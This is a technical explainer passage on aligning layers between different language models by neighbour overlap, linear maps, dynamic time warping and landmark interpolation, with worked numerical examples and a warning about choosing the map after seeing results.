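The models can have different widths and tokenisers, because the method compares only lists of texts. With 1,000 texts, two unrelated layers would share about 1% of their neighbours.

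*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) illustrates the idea with one text, for which layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten neighbours. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so these layers are at about 31% and 48% of their models' depth. A single text is weak evidence, but it shows that layers at quite different relative depths can agree strongly.

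Measuring the similarity of two layers by the error of a linear map between them is riskier. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 1.55 million pairs of tokens. At the middle layers, the maps fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, but when the mapped vectors went through the other model's output matrix, accuracy on exam questions was 0%, and it rose only at the final blocks.

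This doesn't prove that the middle layers lack counterparts. A middle-layer state isn't yet a prediction, so even the target model's own state would probably give poor predictions if fed directly into the output matrix. Feeding the mapped vector into the target model's next layer would be a fairer test. The near-perfect fit is suspicious, because a map with a few thousand inputs can't normally reproduce 1.55 million different vectors. Massive activations may explain it, since a few huge, nearly constant values can make the relative error tiny even if the map gets everything else wrong.

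For neurons, it is better to calculate the similarity from each layer's MLP activations than from the residual stream. The stream's states at neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the best-matching layer can be hard to tell from the second best.

### Keeping the layers in order

Matching each layer separately can produce crossings. In this invented example, the numbers are similarities between a three-layer model A and a four-layer model B:

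| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The best match for A2 is B4, and the best match for A3 is B3, so the order is reversed. Dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, rules this out. It turns each similarity into a cost $c = 1 - s$ and finds the cheapest path from the first pair of layers to the last pair, moving forward by one layer in A, in B or in both at each step. The lowest total cost of reaching a pair is

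$$D(l, m) = c(l, m) + \min\{D(l-1, m),\; D(l, m-1),\; D(l-1, m-1)\}$$

Here the path with the lowest total, 1.05, matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and A3 with both B3 and B4. Two other paths have a total of only 1.10, and both match B3 with A2 instead. The match for B3 is therefore uncertain, and reporting only the lowest-total path would be misleading.

The method can stretch one part of a model and compress another, so it can follow the bent lines that learned maps produce, but it can't represent a model that does the same thing in two separate places. If Llama 3.3 70B's two peaks both correspond to the small model's single peak, a map that keeps layers in order has to match that single peak to the dip between them as well, or leave one of the two peaks unmatched.

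### Matching by landmarks

A third approach uses events that researchers can recognise in both models, such as the layer where prediction neurons appear or the point where a probe first succeeds. Suppose these landmarks occur at relative depths $a_1 < a_2 < \dots$ in one model and $b_1 < b_2 < \dots$ in the other. A depth $x$ between $a_k$ and $a_{k+1}$ then corresponds to

$$b_k + \frac{x - a_k}{a_{k+1} - a_k}\,(b_{k+1} - b_k)$$

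When the embedding and the final state are the only landmarks, this is ordinary relative depth. Each additional landmark allows the line's slope to change at that point.

Good landmarks for matching layers are hard to find. Massive activations have sharp boundaries, but OLMo-2-7B has none, and their connection to layers' roles is doubtful. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) offers a landmark more closely related to language understanding. It gave models from several families questions about kinship and used the logit lens to find where relation words became likely. In all the models, this happened from around two thirds of the way through. The exact depth was consistent within model families but varied between them, so landmarks like this could correct for the differences that matter in a cross-family comparison.

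The landmark should be related to the role under study but distinct from it. For agent neurons, a sensible landmark would be the layer where a probe first identifies the verb. The transition measures that Hu and colleagues used seem too unstable to serve as landmarks unless they are averaged over many texts.

### One pair of layers under four maps

Suppose the neurons for two roles, X and Y, are most common in layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, but in Qwen3 8B those for X are most common in layer 9 and those for Y in layer 13. The two models match on a role if its peak in Qwen3 8B is within one layer of the layer that the relative-depth map predicts.

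| Map | Predicted layer in Qwen3 8B | Role X (layer 9) | Role Y (layer 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | 8 | Agree | Disagree |
| Same relative depth | 9 | Agree | Disagree |
| Same number of layers from the end | 12 | Disagree | Agree |
| Start and end of massive activations as landmarks | 13 | Disagree | Agree |

For the last row, the midpoint of layer 8 is at 23.4% of Llama's depth. The landmarks at 6.3% and 96.9% in Llama correspond to 19.4% and 97.2% in Qwen, so the formula gives 34.2% of Qwen's depth, which is inside layer 13. Matching by landmarks instead of relative depth removes the agreement on X and creates one on Y, even though the neurons are in the same layers as before.

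A peak placed at random among Qwen's 36 layers would fall within one layer of any single prediction about 8% of the time, because three layers count as a match. If researchers try all four maps and report the one that works, eight layers count as a match and the chance rises to 22%. They should therefore choose the map before looking at the selective neurons, and estimate it from ordinary text. Fitting an ordered map to the role profiles would be circular, because enough stretching can align any two profiles that each have a single peak.
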